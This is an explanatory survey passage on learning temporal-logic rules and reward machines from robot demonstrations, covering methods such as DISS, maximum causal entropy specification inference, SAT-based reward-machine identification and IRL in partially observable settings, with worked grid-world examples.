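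The algorithm arranges the candidate rules in a graph, with arrows from stricter rules to looser ones. It starts at "false", which no trajectory satisfies, and follows the arrows. At each rule, it counts the demonstrations that pass. If a stricter rule directly before it fits just as many, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, the looser rule fits at least one more demonstration, and the algorithm computes q to see whether this gain outweighs the loss of strictness.

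In the experiment, the robot was given the requirements to reach a charger and avoid lava, and five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to charge while wet. A small grammar generated 930 candidates for this extra requirement by combining the four colours with logical operators and past-tense operators such as "since". One of the wrong candidates required the robot to be wet before entering lava. The search computed q for 172 candidates, about 18 per cent of the list, and returned exactly the rule against charging while wet in about 95 seconds.

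Because the known and learned requirements are both pass-or-fail rules, the robot could join them with "and". A designer who adds two reward functions has to choose their relative scale, and a poor choice can make it worthwhile to break one requirement. The experiment shows that demonstrations can reveal a missing memory requirement, but the conditions were favourable because the grid was small, half the task was known in advance, and the correct rule was among the candidates. If the correct rule had been missing, the algorithm would have returned the best of the wrong ones.

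### Bad luck and bad choices

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the score's model treats those outcomes as if the demonstrator had chosen them along with the actions, a flaw inherited from the older maximum entropy method.

Suppose the demonstrator must choose between a short route that succeeds half the time and a long one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With λ = 10, the model weights the short route by 0.5e¹⁰ + 0.5 and the long route by 0.9e¹⁰ + 0.1. It therefore predicts that the demonstrator takes the short route 36 per cent of the time and almost never fails. No real demonstrator could fail so rarely, because even the long route fails one time in ten.

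*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces this model with maximum causal entropy. The learner averages over the possible outcomes of each route before comparing the routes. The two weights become exp(10 × 0.5) and exp(10 × 0.9), so the predicted share of the short route falls to about 2 per cent.

The change also lets the learner make better use of failed demonstrations. Under the original score, every failure counts against a rule by the same factor, whether the demonstrator wandered off or was unlucky. The causal version evaluates each action by what the demonstrator could have known at the time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia test both versions on a single trajectory in which an agent heads for a yellow tile, slips, and never completes its task. The original model ranks the true task last, while the causal model makes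 it more than three times as likely as the alternatives, which include having no task at all.

The causal model is harder to compute. The learner has to compute the soft values backwards from the end of the task, where a success is worth λ and a failure 0. It averages at each random event and applies log Σ exp at each choice. The learner adjusts λ by bisection to match the demonstrator's success rate. If every history needs its own branch, ten steps with four moves and two outcomes each give up to 8¹⁰ branches, or about a billion.

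Most of these branches are redundant for a pass-or-fail rule. Once the robot has touched lava, nothing it does later matters, and two histories that leave it on the same tile with the same remaining requirements have identical futures. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store the calculation in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that merges identical branches and leaves out choices that cannot affect the result. An omitted choice among four actions still adds ln 4 to the soft value, because ln Σ exp over four equal values v is v + ln 4. The algorithm makes this correction as it goes. They prove that, for a fixed environment and a fixed automaton that checks the rule, the diagram grows at most linearly with the length of the task.

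The test used an 8-by-8 grid where every move had a 1-in-32 chance of slipping to the left. Five of the six demonstrations completed the charger task within ten steps. In the sixth, the agent got wet and kept slipping, so it could not dry off in time. The learner received no label showing which demonstration had failed. The diagram for the full task needed only 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build. The full task scored 27 nats above "no task", while the runner-up, which left out the requirement to avoid lava, scored 15 nats above it. This difference makes the full task about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up.

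"Avoid lava" on its own scored 22 nats below "no task". This could not happen under the original score, where a rule that every demonstration obeys always scores at least as high as no rule. An agent trying only to avoid lava would presumably stay well away from it and have no reason to cross the grid to a charger, so the causal model assigns the demonstrated actions low probability.

This experiment compared only eight rules, which the researchers had written themselves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how a learner should find candidate rules to score and how to set their prior probabilities to avoid overfitting.

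### Turning demonstrations into labelled examples

The usual algorithms for finding a small automaton need sequences labelled as right or wrong. Demonstrations contain few failures, and those may not be labelled. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) present a method in which the learner generates its own labelled examples, using the causal model to decide which ones to generate.

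Suppose a robot slips into water, goes to a brown tile, and then heads for a charger. If the learner's current guess is "reach a charger and avoid lava", the detour to the brown tile is odd, because the robot could have gone straight to the charger. The detour would make sense if the direct route failed the task. DISS therefore adds the direct route to its examples with the label "fail" and looks for a small automaton consistent with the labelled examples. One of the simplest requires the robot to dry off on a brown tile between water and charger.

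More generally, DISS repeats a cycle:

1. An identification algorithm proposes a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. At the start there are none.
2. A planner calculates how an agent pursuing that rule would behave, and how surprising the demonstrations are. The surprise of a demonstration is −ln of its probability.
3. DISS looks for a point in a demonstration where a change in the value of leaving the path would reduce the surprise. It samples a trajectory that leaves the path there, reverses the label that the current rule gives it, and adds it to the examples.

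The derivative of the surprise determines which way the label should change. If the demonstrator rejected an attractive alternative, lowering that alternative's value makes the demonstrated choice less surprising, so DISS marks a passing alternative as a failure. If the demonstrator took an action that looks too risky, DISS can instead take a failing trajectory that might have followed the action and mark it as a success.

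Suppose that in the water example the direct route to the charger succeeds with probability 0.95 and the detour with probability 0.90. If λ = 10 and the choice of route is a single decision, the planner predicts the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38 per cent. When the rule no longer accepts the direct route, that route's probability of success falls to 0 and the detour becomes almost certain.

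Some invented labels will be wrong, so DISS uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the search goes on. Every ten rounds, it also returns to one of its best earlier candidates. DISS scores each candidate by adding the length of its description to how surprising the demonstrations are under it, and lower scores are better. This discourages memorisation because an automaton that stores ten exact paths has a long description.

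Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried DISS on two versions of the charger task. In the first, they gave the learner the lava and charger requirements and one unfinished demonstration, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the second, they gave it two complete demonstrations but neither requirement. Its biggest improvement came at about round 15, when it learned that touching lava makes success impossible. These searches were short given the billions of possible four-node automata, although the strong preference for small automata helped.

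DISS also outperformed two simpler searches, one that listed automata in order of size and one that chose at random where to leave the demonstrated path. With two demonstrations, DISS ran for 542 seconds, the ordered search for 617 and the random search for 764. With one demonstration, DISS took 353 seconds, the ordered search 820 and the random search 464. The researchers prefer to compare the number of automata tried, because most of the running time comes from the planner and would change with a different one. Both simpler searches were written to represent earlier kinds of method and were not the original programs.

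The learned automata captured the drying rule but disagreed with the true automaton about some sequences that continue after a visit to a certain colour. This had almost no effect on behaviour, because one tile of that colour was effectively a dead end on this map with 15 steps to plan over. Many of the competing automata had exactly the same cost. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out, a learner also cannot discover that a task forbids lava from a map that has none. More rounds of search would not help in either case, because the demonstrations do not contain the information.

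### Other ways to choose a rule

Kasenberg and Scheutz inferred LTL formulas from behaviour in 2017. Their method compares the violations expected of an optimal agent with those expected of a random one. It calculates the optimal agent's violations on an explicit product of the environment and the formula's automaton. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, the method is slow even with two states and two actions, and it doesn't yield a likelihood that a learner could combine with a prior.

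Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) use Bayesian inference over formulas built from templates. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, object that someone has to supply the templates beforehand. A template such as "visit these places in some order" greatly narrows the search and can give good results from few demonstrations if the task fits the template. The grammar behind the 930 candidates also restricts the form of the formulas, but less tightly.

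Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) assume that the expert is roughly optimal, so a path with a much lower cost than the demonstrated one probably breaks the rule, and the learner can treat it as a negative example. DISS generates examples on similar grounds, but it also handles random environments and does not require nearly optimal experts. Chou's approach works well with a careful expert in a predictable environment, where a seemingly wasted step is strong evidence of a hidden requirement. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) still cites the work of Shah and Chou for learning LTL from demonstrations.

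Watanabe and colleagues learn an automaton directly, which avoids translating a formula into an automaton that may be very large. Their example is an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching coral. They adapt algorithms that merge nodes of an automaton when the evidence suggests that the nodes play the same role. An incorrect merge could produce an automaton that allows a collision with coral, even if no demonstration contains one. Their algorithm therefore enforces safety rules throughout learning, though someone must state those rules. In their experiments, the learned automata never included unsafe behaviour.

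*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) removes the need for templates in another way. It treats the expert as maximising a known task reward under an unknown temporal constraint. One part of the system trains a robot to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other part searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the robot's trajectories violate. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates formulas and swaps pieces between them. As the two parts alternate, the robot's shortcuts serve as the negative examples.

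In one navigation task, the true rule required the robot to stay at least 0.2 units from red regions, and at least 0.25 from blue ones until it came within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the system learned a formula of nearly the same form, with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. In new environments, only 1.3 per cent of trajectories that satisfied the learned formula broke the true rule. In a second task, which was to visit red, green and blue in that order, the figure was 18.5 per cent. The search rejects any formula that a demonstration violates, so a single failed demonstration that isn't marked as a failure could eliminate the correct formula. The original likelihood score tolerates such failures.

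### Dynamics, labels and degrees of success

Cho and colleagues need no model of the dynamics because their robot learns by trial and error. The likelihood methods do need one, and errors in it can greatly change their results. In the earlier table, a random robot completes the charger task 2 per cent of the time. If the correct figure were 4 per cent and the other rates stayed the same, the task's score would fall from 3.20 to 2.58 nats, and its lead over the eight-step version would shrink from about 1,000 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A simulator can estimate the rate from random runs, but a reasonably precise estimate would take millions of runs for a rule that random actions satisfy once in 100,000 attempts.

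All these methods also take the labels, or the measurements behind them, as given. If the robot's records don't distinguish brown tiles from plain ones, no formula or automaton built from those records can express the drying rule. Cho and colleagues relax this assumption slightly by learning thresholds, such as how close counts as touching, but they supply the relevant distances themselves.

Faulty sensors can also make some of a recording's labels wrong. To handle this, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, group each recorded sequence with all sequences that differ from it in at most k label values. They then look for the shortest formula that fits at least one sequence in nearly every group, so the learner can change a recording's labels when this leads to a simpler rule. The method needs recordings that people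 have already sorted into good and bad behaviour, and ordinary demonstrations aren't sorted this way.

The method's results so far are modest, and Fahim and colleagues call them preliminary. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four runs, the method instead learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied, which reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature condition. The learned formulas were mostly closer to the true rule than those of an existing method, but none of the ten learned in the two sets of tests matched it exactly.

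A pass-or-fail specification also counts any violation as a failure, however slight. In another test by Cho and colleagues, a robot had to keep a peg in contact with both a hole and its gripper while inserting it, so a single moment of lost contact was a failure. The robot trained with holes tilted by up to 10 degrees and then faced tilts of 45 and 90 degrees. It violated the true rule in 63.3 per cent of the new trials, although the violations were small on average. Cho and colleagues therefore train the robot using a robustness value, which measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or breaks a formula. If the robot must stay at least 0.2 units from a red region and comes within 0.19, the value is −0.01. This value measures the size of the violation, but not how much it would matter to the expert.

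A pass-or-fail rule also ignores differences between successful trajectories. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot directly express a goal such as running as fast as possible. They suggest using "win the race" instead, because a runner who might lose at any moment has a reason to hurry. This works when the task has a natural finishing condition. But if an expert accepts a ten-step route to a charger and strongly prefers a four-step one, both routes pass, and the original score multiplies their probabilities by the same p/q.

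Watanabe and colleagues recover some of this information by attaching probabilities to the transitions of their automaton. If eight of ten demonstrations visit the shipwreck before the fish, the automaton can record that order as more common, and the robot can weigh this against the energy it would use. The expert may prefer that order, but its frequency may also reflect where the earlier missions happened to start. Distinguishing these explanations requires a model of what the expert gains from each order, which means inferring amounts of reward as well as the memory that triggers them.

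## How can a graded reward with memory be inferred, and when is the answer unique?

An office robot can fetch coffee from two coffee makers. It earns a reward of 1 for bringing a weak cup to the office and 2 for a strong one. A reward machine can express this difference, but a pass-or-fail rule can't. The task also needs memory, because the robot's position at the office door doesn't show which cup it is carrying.

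Topper and colleagues use this task to test a method that infers a reward machine from behaviour alone. They still assume a Boltzmann-rational expert and apply Bayes' rule, but the posterior is over reward machines instead of Markov rewards.

### Scoring a whole reward machine

Topper and colleagues record, with each state and action in a demonstration, the labels the expert has met so far. An entry might show that the robot was beside the charger, had already crossed a blue tile, and turned away. To score a candidate reward machine, the learner runs these labels through it to find which node the expert would be in. It then builds the product MDP for that candidate, computes the Q-values, and uses them to work out how probable the expert's action was.

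Suppose a wet robot stands between a charger and a brown drying tile, one step from each. It steps onto the brown tile, comes back and charges. One candidate machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, wet or dry. With γ = 0.9, charging at once then has Q = 1 and the detour has Q = 0.9² = 0.81. With α = 50, an expert following this machine would take the detour about once in 13,000 times. Under the true machine, charging while wet gives no reward and the detour is almost certain. The step onto the brown tile therefore favours the true machine over the candidate by about 13,000 to 1.

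Inferring a reward machine is difficult because there are so many candidates. With three nodes, four labels and two possible rewards, there are 3¹² × 2¹², or about 2.2 billion, ways to fill in the tables of next nodes and rewards. Earlier Bayesian methods sampled many reward functions and averaged them, but Topper and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what the average of two reward machines would mean, so they use simulated annealing to search for the single best machine.

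The search starts with random tables and repeatedly proposes altered ones. In early trials, Topper and colleagues changed one entry at a time, and the search got stuck. This makes sense for the drying rule, where a blue tile has to lead to a new node and the charger has to stop paying in that node, and neither change helps much alone. They therefore let every entry change with some probability, which starts at a half and falls as the search goes on. The search moves from machine R₁ to machine R₂ with probability

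min(1, [P(D|R₂)/P(D|R₁)]^(1/T) · P(R₂)/P(R₁)).

The temperature T falls from 500,000 to 200 during the charger search. Even at T = 200, 200 actions provide only as much evidence as one would without the exponent, so the detour favours the true machine by only 1.05 to 1. Weakening the evidence this way lets the search escape from a mediocre machine that fits slightly better than its neighbours. Standard annealing would apply the exponent to the prior too, but Topper and colleagues apply it only to the likelihood, because the likelihood ratios at α = 50 are so extreme that they would otherwise overwhelm the prior.

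The prior favours simple machines. Each transition stays in its node with probability 3/5 and gives zero reward with probability 3/4. With three nodes and two possible rewards, the prior triples for each additional transition that stays in its node and for each additional reward set to zero. A machine with one more of each therefore has nine times the prior probability, and at T = 200 it takes about 46 detours like the one above to offset this advantage. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations of 25 steps each, which was enough data to discount heavily. But the adjusted score is no longer a posterior probability, and the search returns one machine without reporting which others fit about as well.

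Topper and colleagues ran the search three times on each of three grids and kept the best machine. They then trained a robot on that machine and measured what the robot earned under the true reward. In the plain coffee task, the robot must bring a cup to the office without stepping on any decorations.

| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
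| Charger | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak or strong coffee | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner beats the expert in both coffee tasks because the expert's choices are noisy, while the trained robot maximises the inferred reward. A robot that delivers one strong cup in every episode earns an average of 2.0, so the inferred machine evidently ranked the two kinds of coffee correctly. Topper and colleagues don't give the best possible average for the plain coffee task, which makes the average of 0.68 harder to judge.

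They also gave the learner the correct number of nodes and a list of the possible reward values. The list is a substantial hint. If it contains 0, 1 and 2, the learner starts with the information that something is worth twice as much as something else and only has to identify what. The list also removes most of the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because shaped rewards usually wouldn't be on it. Topper and colleagues suggest a sampling method that could let the number of nodes vary, but had not tried it.

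The tests used the same grids as the demonstrations. A wrong machine that produces the right behaviour on those grids earns as much reward as the true one, so the rewards in the table cannot show whether the learner found the true machine.

### When two histories need different nodes

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, ask how much of a reward machine an expert's behaviour can determine. They begin with an idealised learner that is given the labels, the transition probabilities and the expert's exact action probabilities for every state and every possible label history up to some length. They call these action probabilities a prefix tree policy. The expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, so it takes every action with positive probability.

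The expert's action probabilities depend only on the environment state and the node, so two label histories that lead to different probabilities in the same state must end in different nodes. For example, on the tile beside the charger, the expert usually turns away after "blue" but usually steps onto the charger after "blue, brown". The learner can conclude that these histories end in different nodes without seeing any rewards. Hyde and Santos use conflicting rewards to draw the same kind of conclusion.

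If the expert acts the same way after two histories, the histories may still end in different nodes, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

Shehab and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints, to find a machine that fits the conflicting pairs. Each variable stands for a statement such as "label B moves node 2 to node 3", so four nodes and four labels need 64 variables. The constraints require that each combination of node and label leads to exactly one next node, and that the two histories in each conflicting pair end in different nodes. They start with one node and add one at a time until the constraints have a solution, which gives the smallest machine that fits.

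Under a further, optional constraint, repeating a label immediately has no effect, so AAABC counts as ABC. This suits a robot that may spend several steps in one room, but it would be wrong for a task such as pressing a button twice in a row.

The solver finds the nodes and transitions but not the rewards. The learner can then use the nodes and transitions to build the product MDP and infer the rewards with ordinary IRL, requiring each reward to depend only on the node and the new label. Potential shaping is still possible, but with one free potential per node instead of one per state-node pair.

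This leaves several reward machines that no amount of behaviour could tell apart. Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in a given labelled environment if their optimal policies give the same action probabilities for every state and label history. Machines that give the same rewards for every label sequence are always policy-equivalent. Machines that give different rewards can also be policy-equivalent, and for machines with a single node, this is the familiar ambiguity of Markov rewards. Because equivalence depends on the environment, two policy-equivalent machines may lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

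### How long must the histories be?

The learner can only examine histories up to some length, and the expert might behave differently after longer ones. Shehab and colleagues prove that a finite length is enough. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u_max nodes, histories of length

|S| · u_max²

determine a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

To prove this, we suppose that the learned machine fits all histories up to this length but fails on longer ones. Then it sends two long histories to the same node, although the expert acts differently after them in some state. We run the true and learned machines along one of these histories and record the environment state, the true node and the learned node at each step. There are at most |S| · u_max · u_max such triples, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences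 leaves a possible path that ends in the same triple as before.

Repeating this shortens both histories to within the limit. Each still ends in its original true node, so the expert still acts differently after the two histories, and both still end in the same learned node. But the learner has already examined every pair this short, and the solver would have put these two histories in different nodes. The learned machine therefore can't fail on longer histories.

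In the main example, a robot on a 4-by-4 grid must patrol four rooms in the order A, B, C, D, and its moves sometimes slip. The machine has four nodes, so the history length given by the theorem is 16 × 4² = 256. With four labels, there could be up to 4²⁵⁶ histories of that length, far too many to examine. In practice, histories of length 6 were enough. The solver found six machines that fit, all of which were the true machine with its nodes renamed, since there are 3! = 6 ways to name the three nodes other than the starting one. If the true machine has no more than four nodes, it must be among the solutions, so the learner can stop once all the solutions are the same machine under different names.

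Ignoring repeated labels reduced the number of conflicting pairs in this task from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to less than 1. Shehab and colleagues also tried a smaller map with a hallway between the rooms, using histories of length 9. The robot passes through the hallway twice, so the shortest history that reaches the fourth node has five labels instead of three.

In the other two tasks, a robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles, which gives 60 possible arrangements. In the first, it must produce arrangements a, b and c in that order. In the second, it must produce a and then b without passing through arrangement d.

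| Task | States | Maximum nodes | Length in theorem | Length used | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6 renamings of one machine |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | Renamings of one machine |
| Blocks: a, b, c | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2 renamings of one machine |
| Blocks: a, b, avoiding d | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 |

### A prohibition that behaviour only half reveals

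In the task with a forbidden arrangement, a robot that reaches b properly earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. The true machine has a separate final node for each outcome. In both nodes, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert moves blocks completely at random.

The expert's later behaviour therefore doesn't distinguish the histories "a, other, b" and "a, other, d, b", although one obeys the rule and the other breaks it. No conflicting pair separates the two final nodes, so the solver can connect them in many ways. Even if repeating a label has no effect, each label can leave both final nodes where they are, send both to one of them, or send both to the other. With four labels, this alone allows 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. Longer histories wouldn't help, because the expert keeps acting at random.

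When Shehab and colleagues allowed only three nodes, the solver found a single machine, up to renaming. This smaller machine fits the behaviour but doesn't distinguish the good ending from the bad one. Choosing the simplest explanation, as is usual, therefore loses the memory of whether the robot broke the rule.

The demonstrations show that the expert avoids d, and a machine that merges the endings can still express this through the rewards on its transitions. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when the robot arrives at b. A machine could instead give a one-time reward of 10 for b and 0.2 for d, then send the robot to the same final node in both cases. The expert's choices before the end would be the same.

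The missing record matters if someone extends the task. Suppose a designer wants the robot to build c afterwards, but only if it never passed through d. The smaller machine has no node that the new rule could refer to, and a supervisor who checked the final node could not tell whether the robot had complied. The charger task doesn't have this problem, because the expert goes to dry off only when wet. To teach a robot to remember that it broke a rule, a demonstrator has to behave differently after breaking it, for example by undoing the damage or stopping to report it.

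This is difficult when the expert rarely makes mistakes. If entering d lowers the expert's expected return by 9.8 compared with the best alternative, then under the noise model used in these experiments, the expert enters d about once for every 18,000 times it chooses that alternative. The prefix tree policy includes what the expert would do after such a mistake, but a few hundred recorded runs would probably contain no examples. The runs might then show that the expert avoids d but give no evidence about what should happen after a visit.

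A teacher could settle the block-stacking case by saying that the history without d is better. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest correct automaton from such comparisons if the teacher also checks each automaton the algorithm proposes.

### Learning task logic and costs together

If the learner has a score for how well each run went, it can tell good histories from bad ones even when the expert behaves the same way after both. *WFA-IRL* (Wang and Atanasov, 2021) uses such scores to learn the task's logic, then learns the costs of individual actions from the expert's choices. In the paper's simplest task, a robot in a small grid world must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in the next room.

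They represent the task logic as a weighted finite automaton. Instead of being in one node, this automaton keeps a vector of numbers as its memory. Each label multiplies the vector by a matrix, and a final set of weights turns it into a score for the whole run:

h(σ₁…σₖ) = αᵀ · W(σ₁) · … · W(σₖ) · β,

where α is the initial vector, W(σ) is the matrix for label σ, and β holds the final weights. A run counts as a success if its score reaches a known threshold.

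The learner finds these matrices from a table whose rows are beginnings of runs and whose columns are endings. Each entry is the score of the run that joins the two. For the door task, part of the table looks like this:

| Beginning | Ending: goal | Ending: door, goal | Ending: key, door, goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| key, door | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If two beginnings have identical rows, every ending gives them the same score, and the automaton doesn't need to distinguish them. Here the three rows are independent, so the memory needs at least three dimensions. With real data the table is incomplete and noisy, so Wang and Atanasov use singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table using a small number of dimensions.

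The learned automaton defines which runs count as successes, and a planner finds the successful run with the lowest total cost under the current estimates. A neural network supplies these costs, and training adjusts them to make the expert's actions more probable. Together, the automaton and the costs can represent a task in which a ten-step route and a four-step route both succeed but the shorter one is better.

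For each task, the training data contained 32 expert runs with a score of 1 and 128 failed random runs with a score of 0. Wang and Atanasov tested the robot on 64 new layouts. After training on perfect demonstrations of the door task, it earned an average return of 0.797, against 0.798 for the expert. A version without the automaton earned 0.683, and a robot that copied the expert's actions earned 0.364. With noisy demonstrations, the full method earned 0.708 and the expert 0.718.

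However, these tasks are a weak test of hidden memory. The recorded state includes the object the robot is carrying and a picture of the grid, so the learner can see whether the robot has the key. The locked door also forces the robot to do things in the right order. The automaton clearly helped the planner, but the results don't show that it recovered a goal missing from the visible state.

In another task, the robot had to move a ball that blocked a door, unlock the door with a key and pick up a box. The perfect demonstrations always moved the ball before picking up the key. On one new layout, it was more efficient to pick up the key first, but the automaton did not classify this order as a success, so the robot took a less efficient route. Moving the ball first had been the expert's best choice on the training layouts, and the learner treated that order as part of the task.

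### From exact probabilities to recorded runs

In practice, a learner has to estimate the expert's action probabilities from recorded runs, which introduces sampling error into the first step of Shehab and colleagues' method. Suppose the expert turns left half the time after each of two histories. If the learner sees ten decisions after each history, the number of left turns will differ between them about 82 per cent of the time by chance. If the learner treated every difference as a conflicting pair, the solver would have to add nodes that the task doesn't need. The solver treats each pair as a strict requirement, so one false pair can rule out the true machine.

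The learner could ignore small differences, but it would then need many more observations. A standard statistical test needs about 390 decisions after each history to reliably distinguish turning left 50 per cent of the time from turning left 60 per cent of the time.

The first version of the paper assumed exact probabilities and left finite samples to future work. The later journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab and colleagues, 2025), extends the results to the case where an optimal expert's policy must be estimated from sampled demonstrations. It also adds examples with a robotic arm that moves in a continuous space and with data from experiments on mice. More data would not solve the separate problem of an expert whose habits depart from the assumed model, because the learner would become more certain of those habits and could add extra nodes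 to represent them.

### Learning the labels and choosing what to observe

All of this assumes that the learner already knows which states share a label. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, drop that assumption for robots that learn from images. Their method identifies the important events and the reward machine together, and they report that a robot trained with the inferred machine learned an optimal policy.

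Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, study what the learner can recover in principle without labels. The learner still knows the expert's action probabilities, now given each sequence of states. The SAT solver receives extra variables that assign one label to each state, and must find labels and transitions that together are consistent with every conflicting pair. Histories of length |S| · u_max² are again sufficient, by the same loop-cutting argument.

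In one test, a warehouse robot on a 4-by-4 grid had to travel back and forth between a pick-up tile and a drop-off tile while avoiding four danger tiles. Using histories of length 9, the solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true machine and its labels. The solver gave the pick-up, drop-off and danger tiles separate labels and grouped the other tiles together.

The number 12 fits a machine with three nodes and four labels, which allows 2! × 3! = 12 renamings. Picking up and dropping off need only two nodes, so the third presumably records a visit to the danger zone. If so, the expert must behave differently after such a visit than at either of the other nodes. In the block-stacking task, by contrast, the forbidden node produced exactly the same behaviour as another node.

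Learning without labels takes much more computation. For the patrol task, histories of length 9 produced about 414 million conflicting pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues used a random sample of these pairs and recovered the correct rooms and machine. They found 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to name the nodes and the six ways to name the labels.

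They also developed an active version that chooses which longer histories to examine. It starts with the machines that fit the short histories and searches for two longer paths that end on the same tile, where about half of the machines send both paths to the same node and the rest send them to different nodes. The learner then queries the expert's action probabilities after each path. If the probabilities differ, it can discard every machine that sends both paths to the same node. If they match, it can't discard any machines, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

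For the patrol task, 1,152 machines fit the histories of length 6. These are 32 different machines, each counted once for each of the 36 ways of naming its nodes and labels. Five questions that each halved the candidates would be enough to find the right one. In the experiment, the learner could ask about 250 pairs each time it lengthened the histories by one step, and it rated the possible questions using a sample of 200 machines. By length 13, 96.6 per cent of the trials had only the 36 correct solutions left. When the learner chose pairs at random, an average of 378 solutions remained.

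The active version stored 0.15 gigabytes of conflicting pairs and took 3,545 seconds, compared with 7,186 seconds for the exhaustive version. It spent about two-thirds of its time on the initial problem with histories of length 6. In the warehouse task, it started from more than 150,000 possible machines at length 3. With a sample of 100 machines, it reached the correct solutions by length 12 in all 15 trials, whereas random questions had achieved almost nothing by length 20.

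These reductions are in computation, and answering the questions could still take a lot of work. Each question is about how the expert would act after two particular paths. Going from length 6 to length 13 allows up to 1,750 such pairs, or 3,500 paths. The program can look up the probabilities for a simulated expert, but with a human demonstrator, someone would have to recreate each path and watch the person act several times. Even ten observations per path would mean 35,000 demonstrations.

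The active version stops when all the remaining solutions are renamings of one machine. In the block-stacking task with four nodes, it would never stop, because the expert's behaviour doesn't distinguish the two endings. Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping when all the remaining machines are policy-equivalent, so the learner would at least know that further observations in the same environment are useless. They describe the method as a foundation rather than a complete practical system, since it still needs a finite set of states and actions and the policy of an optimal expert.

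The method is meant to find only hidden task state, but hidden environment state can also make an expert's behaviour depend on the past. An expert that visits a charger and finds it dead will avoid that charger later, so the expert acts differently in the same place before and after the visit. A learner that attributes all such differences to the task would add a node for the dead charger and treat a fact about the world as part of the goal.

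## What happens when the learner cannot see everything the expert saw?

An expert might avoid a charger because it was dead last time. A learner can miss a fact like this about the world in different ways, which have different effects on the reward it infers.

Sometimes the expert and the learner share the same partial view. For example, neither can see whether a charger works, but the expert can hear whether it hums, and the recording includes the sound. The expert may walk over to listen before choosing a route. If the learner assumes that the expert already knew whether the charger worked, it can explain the walk only by supposing that the expert likes being near that charger, so it infers a reward for checking.

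Sometimes the expert sees things the learner can't. For example, the expert may read an indicator light that a robot learner has no sensor for. The expert's well-informed choices then look random to the learner, which infers that the expert has weak preferences or is careless.

A recording can also omit things the robot can see when it acts. If the log leaves out the indicator light, the learner makes the same mistake as if the robot had no light sensor, but better records would correct the mistake. If a wall blocks the camera, whole steps are missing from the recording, and the learner has no direct evidence about anything that happens only behind the wall.

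### An expert who has to find out

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extend IRL to POMDPs in which the learner shares the expert's view. The learner knows how the environment works and has the expert's observations as well as its actions, so it can use Bayes' rule to reconstruct the expert's belief at every step. Beliefs then take the place of states. The reward for action a at belief b is the average over the states that the expert considers possible:

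R(b, a) = Σ b(s)·R(s, a).

In one test problem, an agent stands in front of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one sound from the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second sound from the left, the agent is 97 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. An optimal expert therefore listens at least twice.

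The game restarts after each opened door, so an expert who knew where the tiger was would only waste time by listening. A learner that assumes the expert knew this must infer that listening is worth at least as much as opening the safe door. A learner that uses beliefs can explain the same behaviour with a reward of −1 for listening.

Using beliefs makes the problem much harder computationally. A finite MDP has a finite number of policies that take a fixed action in each state. A POMDP policy must choose an action for every belief, and beliefs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many policies to compare.

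A finite-state controller is one way to represent a POMDP policy. It has a finite number of memory states, each with an action, and moves between them as observations arrive. The optimal controller for the tiger problem has five memory states, which keep track of what the agent has heard. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, point out that some POMDPs have no optimal policy with finite memory.

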